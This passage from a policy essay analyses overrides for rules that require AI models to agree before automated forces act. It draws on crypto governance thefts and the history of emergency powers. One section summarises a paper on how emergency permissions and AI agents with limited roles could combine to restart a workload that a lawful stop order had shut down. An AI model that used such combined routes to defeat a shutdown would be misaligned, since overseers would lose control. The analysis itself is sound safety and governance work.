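People with deposits in Beanstalk voted on changes to it, and larger deposits carried more votes. Changes ordinarily had a seven-day waiting period, according to LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit*, but the emergency procedure allowed a change after 24 hours if about two-thirds of the votes supported it. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the design fault was that votes counted as soon as somebody acquired them. An attacker could therefore borrow a majority. One attacker did this with a loan of about $1 billion that lasted for a single transaction, and used the votes to approve a transfer of Beanstalk's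 funds.

Estimates of the damage differ because much of it was in Beanstalk's own currency, which collapsed. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on similar organisations, puts the total at about $182 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, counts about $77 million in users' other assets. Morris reports in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (2022) that emptying the account took 13 seconds.

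The two-thirds majority requirement gave little protection because one person could borrow all the votes it required. If the threshold had been higher, that person would only have needed to borrow more. An override that needs three signatures has the same weakness if one plotter can get all three by a single method, such as appointing the three officials.

Beanstalk's 24-hour waiting period did run, but the developers didn't realise that an attack was under way. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the attacker disguised the proposal as a donation to Ukraine, and that the developers noticed it and "thought it was very strange". After the theft they shut down voting and paused the system, so they seem to have had the means to stop the proposal during the wait.

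The wait also came too early, before the decisive vote, and the transfer followed the vote immediately. Maker, an older lending system, had fixed a related weakness two years earlier. According to *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020), researchers warned Maker on 7 February 2020 that somebody could take over its voting, and later added that borrowed money made this easier. On 21 February Maker turned on a 24-hour delay between a vote and its result taking effect, so an attacker can't take Maker's funds and repay the loan in one transaction.

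The equivalent for the minister's override is a delay that starts once the minister has signed a specific order. If the delay started when a commander first requested an override, objectors would have less information, because they wouldn't yet know whether the minister would approve it or in what form.

### Ronin and Drift

Two larger thefts from similar systems are weaker evidence about overrides, because neither attacker used an emergency procedure.

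The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for an online game. Moving money out of it required approval from five of nine validators, the computers that check and sign transactions. Sky Mavis ran four of them, so an attacker who took over the company's systems would still have been one approval short.

Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how attackers got the fifth approval. In November 2021 a surge of users overloaded the network, and Sky Mavis asked for help from the Axie DAO, a community organisation that ran another validator. The Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 the attackers got into Sky Mavis's systems through one employee and used the old permission to obtain the fifth signature. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, together worth more than $500 million. The FBI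 attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers.

The attack passed through the ordinary rule, which the temporary permission had weakened. The software still required five signatures, and all five were valid, but the permission meant that an attacker needed to break into only one organisation instead of two. It stayed in place for months after the reason for it had gone. Sky Mavis didn't discover the theft for six days, because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals.

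A concurrence requirement could weaken in the same way. If company B's model went offline during a flood and company A temporarily signed for it, company A's judgement alone would satisfy a two-of-three rule, and the gate would still record two approvals. If the arrangement stayed in place after the flood, only somebody who checked which company controlled each signing key would notice.

Drift, a trading platform, lost its funds on 1 April 2026. Despite its name, Drift's Security Council handled the normal running of the platform, including opening new markets and changing withdrawal limits. Its approval rule was weak from the start because any two of its five members could approve a change with immediate effect.

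According to *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), by the security company BlockSec, the attackers tricked two members into signing transactions whose real effect they didn't understand. The signatures had no expiry, so the attackers could hold them until they were ready. The withdrawals then took about 12 minutes. BlockSec estimated the loss at $285 million, while Drift later put it at $295 million. Drift (2026) reported that the security firm Mandiant had traced the theft to a North Korean group.

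Routine activity at Drift seems to have helped the attackers. On 27 March Drift replaced a council member, which cancelled the signatures the attackers had collected. By 30 March they again had the two they needed. BlockSec suggests that the change may have made the new signatures easier to collect, since members expect more signing requests during a handover. The attackers also acted about a minute after Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal. Legitimate overrides could help disguise an illegitimate one in the same way.

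The Drift theft took far longer to prepare than to carry out. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) describes how people posing as a trading firm met Drift's staff at conferences from autumn 2025, worked with them and deposited over $1 million of their own money. Two council members who looked independent on paper had therefore been subjected to the same months-long deception. Officials who can jointly override the models would also be vulnerable to this kind of deception, especially if they all rely on the same advisers.

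People study these three thefts because the approval systems failed, so the thefts can't show how often such systems fail. The thieves also wanted money, which they could move out of reach within hours, whereas someone who seizes a state with a stolen override has to keep control of it. But cancelling the override afterwards may not help if the drones have already removed the people who would have resisted.

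### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

The Axie DAO's permission caused no harm until an attacker combined it with access to Sky Mavis. In a November 2026 paper, Sahoo and Shenk examine how emergency permissions can combine even when everyone follows the rules. They use the term "compute-sovereignty capture" for when civilian authorities can no longer exercise some essential control over important computing, such as the power to stop it, and have no independent way to regain that control.

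Their example is an imaginary military computing network. The government has lawfully ordered a dangerous AI workload shut down. Five AI agents run the network, and each has a limited job, such as scheduling work, defending against hackers or restarting failed services. Four offices each relax one rule to cope with an emergency.

- The executive expands the list of people and systems in the chain of command.
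- The cloud operator lets its scheduling agent decide for itself which work is critical.
- The identity team makes emergency credentials renewable.
- The cyber command lets its agent flag suspicious users without prior approval.

Sahoo and Shenk then check whether the stopped workload could restart under each of the 16 combinations of these permissions, including the one with no permissions. No single permission defeats the stop order, but seven combinations do: two of the six pairs, all four sets of three, and the full set of four.

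The two permissions in each dangerous pair come from different offices, the executive and the cyber command in one pair and the cloud operator and the identity team in the other. Each office could review its own change carefully, correctly conclude that the change could not defeat a stop order by itself, and approve it. Only someone who reviewed the two permissions together would see the danger.

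The agents show the same pattern. None of the five can restart the workload alone from the normal starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible groups (counting single agents as groups) can. A security flag left over from a routine audit reduces the number of agents needed on one route from three to two. Sahoo and Shenk prove that, in their basic model, conditions left over from earlier episodes never increase the additional authority needed to defeat the stop, and often reduce it. Ronin's forgotten permission fits that description.

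The paper analyzes a small invented system by hand, with no code or experiment. Its agents have fixed permissions and don't learn, plan or scheme. The figure of seven in 16 follows from the rules Sahoo and Shenk chose, so it doesn't mean that 44% of real emergency packages are dangerous. One of the two routes works only if flagging an official as suspicious cancels that official's order. The other resembles common software that automatically restarts whatever it is set to keep running. The paper is also about orders to stop computing, which are closer to an off-switch for weapons than to an override that releases them, and Sahoo and Shenk make no claim about coups.

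A legislature might let the defence minister delegate the override to an aide, while the ministry makes credentials last through a crisis and the army widens the list of permitted targets. Each change might be reasonable, but together they could let an aide authorise force almost anywhere for months. Four permissions can be combined in 11 ways, counting groups of two or more, and ten can be combined in 1,013. A committee couldn't check that many by hand, but software could if one body had the full list of permissions.

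### When the override is the harder route

An override doesn't have to be easier to abuse than the models. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) makes this case for computer systems, where many organisations keep powerful accounts permanently ready for emergencies. The paper argues that such accounts often contribute to the incidents they are meant to solve, and cites a breach at Microsoft in which the attacker used an account with this kind of access. It recommends emergency accounts that have no powers of their own and can only request temporary access. Several people would have to approve each request, and using the account would immediately alert the security team.

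Crowell & Moring draw similar lessons from Drift. They suggest waiting 24, 48 or 72 hours between approving a major action and carrying it out, and requiring approval from a majority, such as three of five. Drift has promised that when it reopens, it will have delays, live alerts and a separate check of what each member is signing.

Measures like these could greatly reduce r for the minister's key. Suppose three officials must sign, a plotter has an independent 10% chance of winning over each one, and objectors stop half of all illegitimate orders during the delay period. Then r is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05%, which is close to the 0.046% chance of getting an illegitimate order past a four-of-five rule. With both routes available, the plotter would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in 49 if r were 2%.

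The estimate assumes the officials decide independently, but Drift shows how one operation can deceive two people. If a third of the officials' errors came from a shared cause, such as a forged briefing, r would rise from 0.05% to about 1.7%. The 50% chance of an objection is also a guess. Beanstalk's proposal was public for a day and nobody stopped it, so visibility helps only if the people watching understand the order and have the authority to block it.

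An override can reduce the total risk of seizure by making the state less likely to abolish the rule. Suppose a state without an override has a 10% chance of abolishing its concurrence requirement out of frustration, and a plotter would then succeed half the time. The chance of seizure is then 5%, even with almost perfect models. If an override added a 2% risk of seizure but cut the chance of abolition to 1%, the total would fall to about 2.5%. In this example, the override is worth having as long as the risk it adds stays below about 4.5%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why a designer can't reject an override just because it adds a route to seizure.

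The risk of seizure also depends on what the override permits. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks in which 16 had working functions to freeze funds and another 19 could have added them with fairly small changes. Like Liqwid's kill switch, these functions don't let a thief take the money, so the blockchain record probably understates the danger of an override that permits the use of force.

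The measures that make an override hard to abuse also make it slow. Gunmen could destroy a power station long before a 24-hour delay ended, and three officials may be impossible to reach during an attack on the capital. A slow override would suit a problem that lasts for days, such as a faulty model that keeps refusing lawful orders. Commanders will want a fast override for sudden attacks, but a fast override would also be the most useful kind to a plotter.

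## What emergency powers have done in states

States have had overrides for more than 2,000 years. An emergency clause in a constitution lets a government do what the rest of the constitution forbids, usually because the ordinary procedure is too slow or has stopped working. Stefan Voigt's *Contracting for Catastrophe* (2021) reports that about 90% of countries have such a clause. Some of the people who invoked these clauses wanted to keep power unlawfully, a motive that most factory and hospital staff who use overrides don't have.

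### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic normally shared its highest office between two consuls, who served for a year and could block each other. In an emergency, a dictator could take sole command. According to Voigt's summary, only the Senate could declare the emergency. The consuls then appointed the dictator, who could not be one of them, for at most six months. During that time other magistrates could not veto his decisions, and neither could the tribunes, who normally protected citizens against officials.

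Under these rules, the Senate judged whether there was an emergency, and a consul chose another person to use the power. A consul who exaggerated a threat would therefore have handed command to someone else. The defence minister in the power-station example, by contrast, both decides that the emergency is real and holds the credential.

Objections to a dictator mostly had to come before his appointment, though the Senate could sometimes act afterwards. In 249 BC the Senate told the consul Claudius Pulcher, who had just lost a fleet, to name a dictator. He named one of his dependants, apparently as an insult, and the Senate made the man step down.

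Most Roman dictators resigned when their task was done. In Livy's account, which is partly legend, Cincinnatus defeated an invading army in 458 BC and resigned on the sixteenth day. The Romans appointed dozens of dictators between about 500 and 202 BC, many of them only to hold an election while the consuls were away. None is known to have used the office to take over the state.

The Romans then stopped appointing dictators for 120 years. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the title in 82 BC, after his army captured Rome in a civil war. Both consuls were dead, and a temporary official chosen by the Senate proposed a law that made Sulla dictator with no time limit. Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could legally kill, rewrote the constitution and eventually retired. Julius Caesar also won a civil war before most of his dictatorships. He held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, then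 received it for a year, for ten years and finally, in 44 BC, for life.

Machiavelli, who admired the dictatorship, argued that it had never harmed Rome while the Romans appointed dictators by the proper procedure. The order of events supports him, because Sulla and Caesar controlled the armies before they became dictators and used the title to make that control look lawful. By then soldiers depended on their generals for land and rewards, whereas the early dictators led citizens who expected to go home after the campaign. The dictatorship's six-month limit seems to have worked because those citizens would have stopped obeying a dictator who stayed on.

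Abolishing the dictatorship did not keep Rome from granting broader emergency powers under another name. After Caesar's murder, Mark Antony had a law passed that permanently abolished the office. In November 43 BC, another law gave Antony, Octavian and Lepidus the power to make laws and appoint magistrates without consulting the Senate. It granted these powers for five years, ten times the old dictatorship's six-month limit.

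### Article 48 and a deadlocked parliament

Germany's Weimar Republic, founded in 1919, gave emergency powers to its sitting president. Article 48 of the constitution applied when public security and order were "seriously disturbed or endangered". The president could then use the army, suspend seven basic rights and, as people came to read the article, issue decrees with the force of law. Parliament was supposed to pass a law defining these powers in detail, but it never did.

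Formally, the president's decrees were subject to two checks: the chancellor or a minister had to countersign each one, and the Reichstag, the lower house of parliament, could cancel it by a simple majority. But the president appointed the chancellor, so the countersignature came from someone who owed the president their job. The president could also dissolve the Reichstag and call an election within 60 days.

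Friedrich Ebert, the first president of the Weimar Republic, used Article 48 of the constitution 136 times by one count, first against uprisings and later against economic problems. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* counts 63 uses in 1923–24 and notes that Ebert gave the powers back after a short period each time. The pro-democratic parties didn't see this as a threat. According to the historian Stibbe, the parties of the centre had concluded by 1923 that a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms could protect democracy and was better than giving full powers to the military.

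The arrangement broke down under Ebert's successor, Paul von Hindenburg. In the summer of 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had no majority for a bill to cover the budget deficit. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1930* describes what followed. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected the bill by 256 votes to 193, and the government issued a modified version as a decree. On 18 July the Reichstag cancelled the decree by 236 votes to 221. Hindenburg immediately dissolved the Reichstag, and the government issued another version by decree.

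The deputies had used the check correctly and lost their seats for it. In the election that September, the Nazi party went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, still the largest party, had good reason to fear another election, so they stopped trying to bring Brüning down and let later decrees stand, even though the Reichstag still had the legal power to object.

Laws and emergency decrees in Germany, 1930–32

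| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Laws it passed | Decrees under Article 48 | Decrees as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 | 5% |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 44 | 56% |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 | 92% |

Within two years the emergency procedure had almost replaced the ordinary one, much as exceptions had become the norm in Norwegian hospitals. Brüning began this routine use of emergency powers, and his successors, Franz von Papen and Kurt von Schleicher, continued it. The German parliament's history *The Weimar Republic (1918–1933)* describes Brüning as still committed to democracy, but his successors as openly working to end the republic.

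In July 1932 Papen used Article 48 to take over the government of Prussia, by far the largest German state, whose parliament was deadlocked. This gave him control of the Prussian police. Prussia sued, and three months later a court restored some of its ministers' rights but left Papen's side in control of the police. When the Reichstag met in September, 512 of the 560 deputies who voted supported a Communist motion against Papen's government, according to Weimarer Republik e.V. But Papen had brought an order dissolving the Reichstag, and new elections followed.

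Article 48 did not bring down the republic by itself, as the Holocaust Museum notes. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so no democratic majority was possible, with or without emergency powers. But the decrees had removed much of the pressure to find a majority while one might still have existed. In 1930 Brüning made little serious effort to negotiate with the Reichstag because he knew that Hindenburg would sign his decrees.

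### The Reichstag Fire Decree

Hindenburg made Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 27 February, six days before an election, fire damaged the Reichstag building. Hitler's government called the fire the start of a Communist revolution, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48. The decree suspended personal liberty, free speech, press freedom, the rights of assembly and association, the privacy of letters and telephone calls, and protections against searches and confiscation. It also let the national government take over the powers of the states.

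Historians still argue about who set the Reichstag fire, but the decree would have worked just as well whoever did it. It required only a frightening event and a president willing to accept the government's explanation within a day. The police began arresting Communists at once, and the arrests looked legal.

Nobody could cancel the decree, because Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag at the start of February. When a new Reichstag met in March, the government kept out all 81 Communist deputies without banning their party, as Morsey (1992) notes in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, a collection of documents on the Enabling Act. That act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag. It needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94.

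Excluding these members resembles replacing the models that refuse an order, but the exclusions did not decide the result. If the 81 Communists and the 26 missing Social Democrats had all voted against the act, it would still have passed with about 69% of the vote. A supermajority requirement is a weak protection when one side controls the police. Hitler needed the votes of the Catholic Centre Party, which supported the act after he had made it promises and while his stormtroopers stood in the hall.

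The Fire Decree had no end date and stayed in force until 1945. The Enabling Act was due to expire after four years, but the Reichstag, by then a one-party body, renewed it. The Bundestag's *Third Reich* counts 19 meetings of the Reichstag after the Enabling Act. The Reichstag passed seven laws in that time, compared with 986 from the government.

### Tunisia's missing court

Tunisia adopted its 2014 constitution soon after a dictatorship fell, and its emergency clause was much stricter than Article 48. Under Article 80, the president could take exceptional measures against an imminent danger, but had to consult the prime minister and the speaker of parliament first. Parliament had to remain in session throughout, and the president could not dissolve it. After 30 days, the speaker or any 30 members could ask the Constitutional Court whether the emergency still existed, and the court had to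 rule within 15 days.

Tunisia's constitution called for a constitutional court within a year of the 2014 elections, but in 2021 the court still did not exist. It was to have 12 judges, four each chosen by parliament, a council of judges and the president. Parliament had to choose its four first, each by a two-thirds majority, but the parties couldn't agree and had elected only one by 2021. That spring parliament tried to lower the majority to three-fifths, but President Kais Saied refused to sign the change, arguing that the deadline for creating the court had passed years before.

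On 25 July 2021 Saied invoked Article 80. He dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament and lifted its members' immunity from prosecution. Soldiers stopped the speaker from entering the building that night. Many Tunisians celebrated, because the economy was in trouble, Covid deaths were high and parliament was unpopular. The emergency therefore had some basis, but suspending parliament plainly violated a clause that required it to keep sitting.

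Nobody could bring the 30-day challenge. In August Saied extended the measures until further notice, and in September he gave himself the power to rule by decree. The following March, members of the suspended parliament met online and voted to cancel his measures, and he dissolved parliament the same day. The emergency effectively ended in July 2022, when a referendum with about 30% turnout approved a new constitution that Saied had largely written himself.

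The two-thirds rule was meant to keep any one party from filling the court with supporters, but it caused a deadlock that left no one to review the override. The president, who had the most to gain from the deadlock, had also blocked the attempt to fix it. A rule requiring several AI models to agree could fail in the same way. If a state let a minister override the models subject to review by a special panel, the override would be more dangerous whenever the panel had no members.

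A working court might not have stopped Saied, who in 2022 replaced the council that oversaw judges and dismissed 57 judges by decree. But a ruling against him in September 2021 would have given officers and officials a clear legal reason to disobey him before he had consolidated his power.

### Whether emergencies cause democracies to decline

Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. A country's democratic qualities were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than at other times.

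The 75% increase is relative. If 4% of democracies eroded in an ordinary year (an illustrative rate), a 75% increase would raise that to 7%, so 93 out of 100 emergency years would still pass without erosion. The estimate also depends on the details of the analysis. An earlier draft, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries over the same years but gave a figure of 59%.

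The greater difficulty is that something else may cause both the emergency and the decline in democracy. A war or an economic collapse can lead a government to declare an emergency and can also damage democracy directly. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as one step in that plan.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. It covers 1,000 years of democratic government, counting each country's years separately. In 100 of them, an ambitious leader is in charge, the country is under an emergency 40% of the time, and the chance of erosion is 20% whether or not there is an emergency. In the other 900, those figures are 15% and 2%. Emergencies cause no erosion in this example, yet erosion occurs in 6.1% of the emergency years and 3.3% of the rest, which makes it about 85% more likely under an emergency.

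Researchers can adjust for differences between countries, but nobody can reliably measure a leader's intentions in advance. Lührmann and Rooney were fairly careful about this in 2019, comparing an emergency to a fever, a possible symptom of a sick democracy that may also make it sicker. The 2020 version says the evidence "strongly suggests" that emergencies get around democratic processes in ways that might encourage decline. The 75% figure is reasonable evidence that an emergency is a warning sign, but much weaker evidence of how much damage the emergency powers themselves do.

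One way to separate the two is to look at emergencies that no politician could have caused. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found decline after emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events, but none associated with natural disasters. This suggests that emergency powers are fairly safe when a government uses them to respond to a natural disaster. It doesn't settle the question for political crises, which matter most for a rule about armed force, because in those the unrest, the leader and the powers all occur together.

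*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (2026), a report by Nadav Dagan and Daphne Benvenisty for the Israel Democracy Institute, compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all of which had been stable democracies for at least 15 years before they declined. Turkey's government declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016 and kept it in place for two years. During that time it purged the civil service, courts and universities, closed media outlets and held a vote on a new constitution that greatly strengthened the president. More than 100,000 public employees lost their jobs, according to *State of Emergency*, a 2024 book by Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt.

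In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government repeatedly rewrote the emergency rules, widening its powers and reducing oversight. From 2015 it declared successive emergencies over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, and often used them for unrelated purposes. We can't judge from these five countries how risky emergencies are in general, because Dagan and Benvenisty chose countries where democracy had already declined. But the cases do show that a government can use someone else's real attempt to seize power to justify a slower attempt of its own.

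### How the wording of the clause matters

Bjørnskov and Voigt have spent about a decade measuring what emergency clauses allow. One part of their index measures how hard it is to declare an emergency, based on how many people or bodies must declare it, how many must approve it, and how many kinds of event justify it. The other part measures what the government gains, such as the power to suspend rights, dissolve parliament, censor the media or seize property. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means effectively dictatorial powers, the average score rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011.

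Governments declare emergencies more often when their constitutions make it easier to do so. This pattern held even in the spring of 2020, when governments everywhere faced the same virus at about the same time. In *This time is different?* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that political incentives largely explained which governments declared an emergency, as they had before the pandemic.

Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Emergencies* (2022) found that after natural disasters, basic human rights suffered more in countries where an emergency was easier to declare. This seems to conflict with Peltz's finding on disasters, but Peltz looked only at established democracies, whereas Bjørnskov and Voigt included autocracies, where rights suffered badly. They also found that more people died in disasters of similar severity when the constitution gave the government more power. They think the most likely explanation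 is that governments used the disaster to gain power instead of saving lives. It's also possible that countries with poor disaster services tend to have powerful presidents, in which case the constitutional powers don't cause the extra deaths.

Countries whose constitutions have no emergency clause are significantly more likely to declare a state of emergency, usually under an ordinary law that a government can change more easily than a constitution. Governments also use other powers in place of a state of emergency. During the pandemic, Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring one. If a state allowed no override of a rule requiring several AI models to agree, its leaders might similarly use some other power that nobody had designed for the purpose.

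Governments also break their own rules on emergency powers. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115, or 13.5%, unlawful. They counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its emergency powers or kept it in place past the legal time limit. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break the rules in these ways.

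The pandemic reversed that pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies. A stronger rule of law and more permissive emergency clauses were both associated with more unlawful behaviour. Democracies may have had more unlawful emergencies partly because they have more rules to break, but that can't explain the result for permissive clauses, which forbid less. Perhaps governments used to broad powers pay less attention to the limits that remain.

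Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. They can't show that the requirement caused this, but one plausible reason is that governments in a hurry skipped the second vote. In March 2020, Serbia's government delayed even a first vote by banning gatherings of more than 100 people and then arguing that parliament could not meet. The emergency ran for about six weeks before parliament gave the confirmation that the constitution required. Requiring another signature on an override protects the public only if the override fails without it. Officials can go ahead without a vote the constitution requires and see who objects, but a release gate could block an order that lacks a required signature.

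### Emergencies that ended, and seizures that needed none

Most states of emergency don't lead to dictatorship. At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014, and 99 governments had one in force in May 2020. The great majority of the democracies among them remained democracies afterwards. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, accepts that emergency powers raise the risk of abuse, but says that using them is not in itself a sign of abuse.

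Rights often recover after an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) examined 850 emergencies in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* and found that a fair share of countries returned very quickly to their earlier level of civil liberties. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, and in some countries it may never have happened. The economist Robert Higgs argued in the 1980s that governments expand in a crisis and never fully shrink back, and some emergencies fit that description well. Egypt's lasted from 1981 until 2012 (Good Authority, *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely*).

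These results favor a narrow override over none. But a low rate of disaster is less reassuring when the disaster is the permanent loss of self-government. If one emergency in 200 ended that way, a country that declared an emergency every two years would have about a 22% chance of losing its democracy within a century.

Leaders have also taken power without using an emergency clause. Hugo Chávez began his first term as president of Venezuela in 1999 by decreeing a referendum on a new constitution, although the existing constitution did not authorise such a referendum. He then arranged the elections to the drafting assembly so that his supporters had an overwhelming majority. Sulla marched his army on Rome. Removing an emergency clause therefore wouldn't protect a state from a popular leader who can rewrite its basic rules, or from a commander whose forces will obey any order.

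An emergency clause still makes it easier to seize power, because it makes the seizure look lawful. Hitler never formally repealed the Weimar constitution, and he based thousands of decrees on the Reichstag Fire Decree. Looking lawful mattered because he needed judges, police officers and civil servants to keep working, and many of them would carry out an order if it had the right signature. A drone that checks for a minister's signature would also carry out the order, and the plotter would not have to reassure it first.

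### When no soldier has to carry out the order

Every emergency in this record depended on people to enforce it. Soldiers turned the speaker away in Tunis and police officers arrested the Communists in Germany, but they could have refused. People in these roles sometimes do refuse or hesitate, as some of the security forces did in Seoul in December 2024 while parliament was resisting martial law. Such failed attempts help keep the historical rate of dictatorship low. If human reluctance had stopped half of all past attempts to use an emergency to seize power, the same attempts with fully obedient drones would have succeeded about twice as often, other things being equal.

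Automation also makes a check that comes afterwards less effective. The Reichstag took two days to cancel Brüning's decree in 1930, which was fast for a parliament, and Tunisia's court would have had until about the 45th day to rule. If armed forces issued 100 orders a day, they could carry out 200 before a body as quick as the Reichstag cancelled the override, and 4,500 before one as slow as the Tunisian court did. Brüning's decree was about taxes, so the government could have refunded any money it had collected. Cancelling the override would stop further orders, but it couldn't reverse any deaths that drones had already caused.

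Emergency powers may be used against the people who are supposed to review them. Saied used soldiers to keep the speaker out of parliament, and Hitler's government arrested deputies who would have voted against it. If an override lets a minister send drones to the building where the reviewing committee meets, the minister can prevent the review. This is much less of a danger if the override covers only one power station and expires that evening.

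An override is probably less dangerous in some respects than the constitutional record suggests. Article 48 let a president make laws on any subject, and the Turkish emergency lasted two years. A minister's override of one refused order is far narrower, and misusing it might not give a plotter control of anything beyond that order. Brüning, Papen and Schleicher also needed nearly three years of decrees to make rule without parliament seem normal.

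But a narrow override works only if its limits hold, and Rome's held only while armed men chose to respect them. Roman soldiers could not be relied on to enforce a time limit, whereas an automated force could reject a credential the moment it expired. It would also obey a credential with no expiry date for as long as the holder wanted, so the power to change the expiry date would matter as much as the power to invoke the override.

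## Legal limits on who may declare an emergency and for how long

If automated forces obey any unexpired credential, the law has to specify who can issue one and how long it lasts. A legislature would first have to decide whether to permit an override at all. Lawyers have argued for a century about whether constitutions should permit emergency overrides, and much of that argument also applies to a release gate.

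### Whether to have an override

In 1922 the German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that a constitution can at most name who decides in an emergency, because nobody can describe in advance every danger a state may face or everything it may have to do in response. He defined the sovereign as whoever decides that the normal rules no longer apply. Schmitt defended Papen's takeover of Prussia in court in 1932 and joined the Nazi party the next year, which is a good reason to distrust his motives but doesn't refute his argument.

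The people who maintain a gate with no override can still make exceptions by updating its code, lowering its threshold or installing new models. They would be sovereign by Schmitt's definition, so the gate is not a counterexample to it, even though it is built to hold back an order whatever any official decides. A legislature that refuses to write an override may therefore still have one, controlled by technicians and whoever commands them, with no defined scope, expiry or record.

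The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter accepted emergency rule but tried to limit it. His 1948 book *Constitutional Dictatorship* set eleven conditions for a temporary dictatorship. Under these conditions, the people who will hold the powers must not decide when the emergency begins or ends. The law must provide at the outset for the dictatorship to end. The measures must go no further than necessary and have no permanent effect, and those who held the powers must answer afterwards for what they did.

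A gate could enforce some of Rossiter's conditions without relying on anyone's good faith. It could reject a declaration signed by the official who would use the powers, and refuse orders after the end date. It couldn't enforce his first condition, that the powers be necessary to save the state and its constitution, because somebody would have to judge that using much the same unclear evidence that had led the models to disagree.

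Oren Gross, a law professor, proposed in 2003 that some emergency actions remain illegal. Under his proposal, an official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe should commit it openly, admit it and let the public decide whether to punish the official or approve the act, for example through a pardon or a law that grants immunity. Gross feared that emergency powers written into law would spread to ordinary times. He hoped that officials who risked prison would break the law only when they were convinced they had to.

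This only works if officials are able to break the law. If a gate has no override, a minister can't break the law even if they are willing to go to prison for it. The state could build an override that is a crime to use unless the legislature later approves. Or it could leave the job to human troops, whom a commander could send to the power station without the models' approval. That is closer to Gross's idea, because the soldiers would also have to decide whether the breach was justified.

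Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, objected that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue may stir up public fear and make arbitrary rule permanent. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, were also impatient with talk of "leaving the Constitution behind" in times of danger. A rule meant to prevent seizures of power faces a further problem, because the public can punish only the plotters who fail.

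Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that legal limits do much in a crisis. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislators and judges defer to a president in an emergency because they lack the information and speed to control him, and that the main restraints are elections and public opinion. A rule in a gate's software, however, can stop an official who would ignore the same rule on paper. But a law has to say who may change the software, and the same doubts apply to that law. Public opinion may also restrain a leader less when the armed forces are machines, because soldiers are part of the public.

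Having an override available can also encourage its use. Ackerman, who favours emergency rules, concedes that officials may start to use them for middling crises. Legislatures rarely repeal such rules. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of Bjørnskov and Voigt's book, only 17 countries have ever dropped emergency provisions from their constitutions, and all but Austria later restored them.

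Leaving out an override is easiest to justify where enough human troops remain to carry out orders that the models wrongly block. In a mostly automated force without an override, commanders would have no lawful way to deal with a deadlock, and the pressure to resolve it would fall on the people who maintain the system that blocks the orders. For such a force, a narrow override with written limits is probably safer, provided the limits work.

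### Separating the declarer from the user

Roman consuls could not appoint themselves dictator, but few modern constitutions have a similar restriction. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that in 2017, 81% of constitutions with emergency provisions let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59% in 1950. Over the same period, the share requiring a second body, usually the legislature, to approve the declaration rose from 44% to 56%. Only 15% expressly forbid dissolving the legislature during an emergency. Tunisia's constitution included this protection, but its president ignored it.

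Ackerman likes the incentive behind the Roman rule but thinks it is impractical today, because a country with an experienced leader would not want to replace that person just as a crisis begins. A concurrence requirement makes it easier to separate declaring an emergency from acting on it, since nobody has to leave office. A judge or the speaker of the legislature could declare an emergency at the power station without being able to direct any weapons. The defence minister could sign the particular order only after that declaration.

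The drawback of requiring two people is that the state needs to reach both during an attack. It could name deputies, but each one gives a plotter another person to deceive or threaten. The judges also need to be more independent of the minister than Weimar's chancellors were of the president whose decrees they countersigned.

### Renewal by rising majorities

An approval given in the first days of a crisis may reflect little more than fear. In 2004, with terrorist attacks in mind, Ackerman proposed making an emergency harder to prolong the longer it lasts. The executive could act alone for at most one week if the legislature is sitting and two weeks if it isn't. After that, the emergency would end unless legislators voted to continue it, and each renewal would need a larger share of the vote. The table applies his percentages to a legislature of 300 in which every member votes.

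| Period | Share needed to continue | Votes needed to continue | Votes enough to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None | None |
| Next two or three months | More than 50% | 151 | 150 |
| Next two months | 60% | 180 | 121 |
| Next two months | 70% | 210 | 91 |
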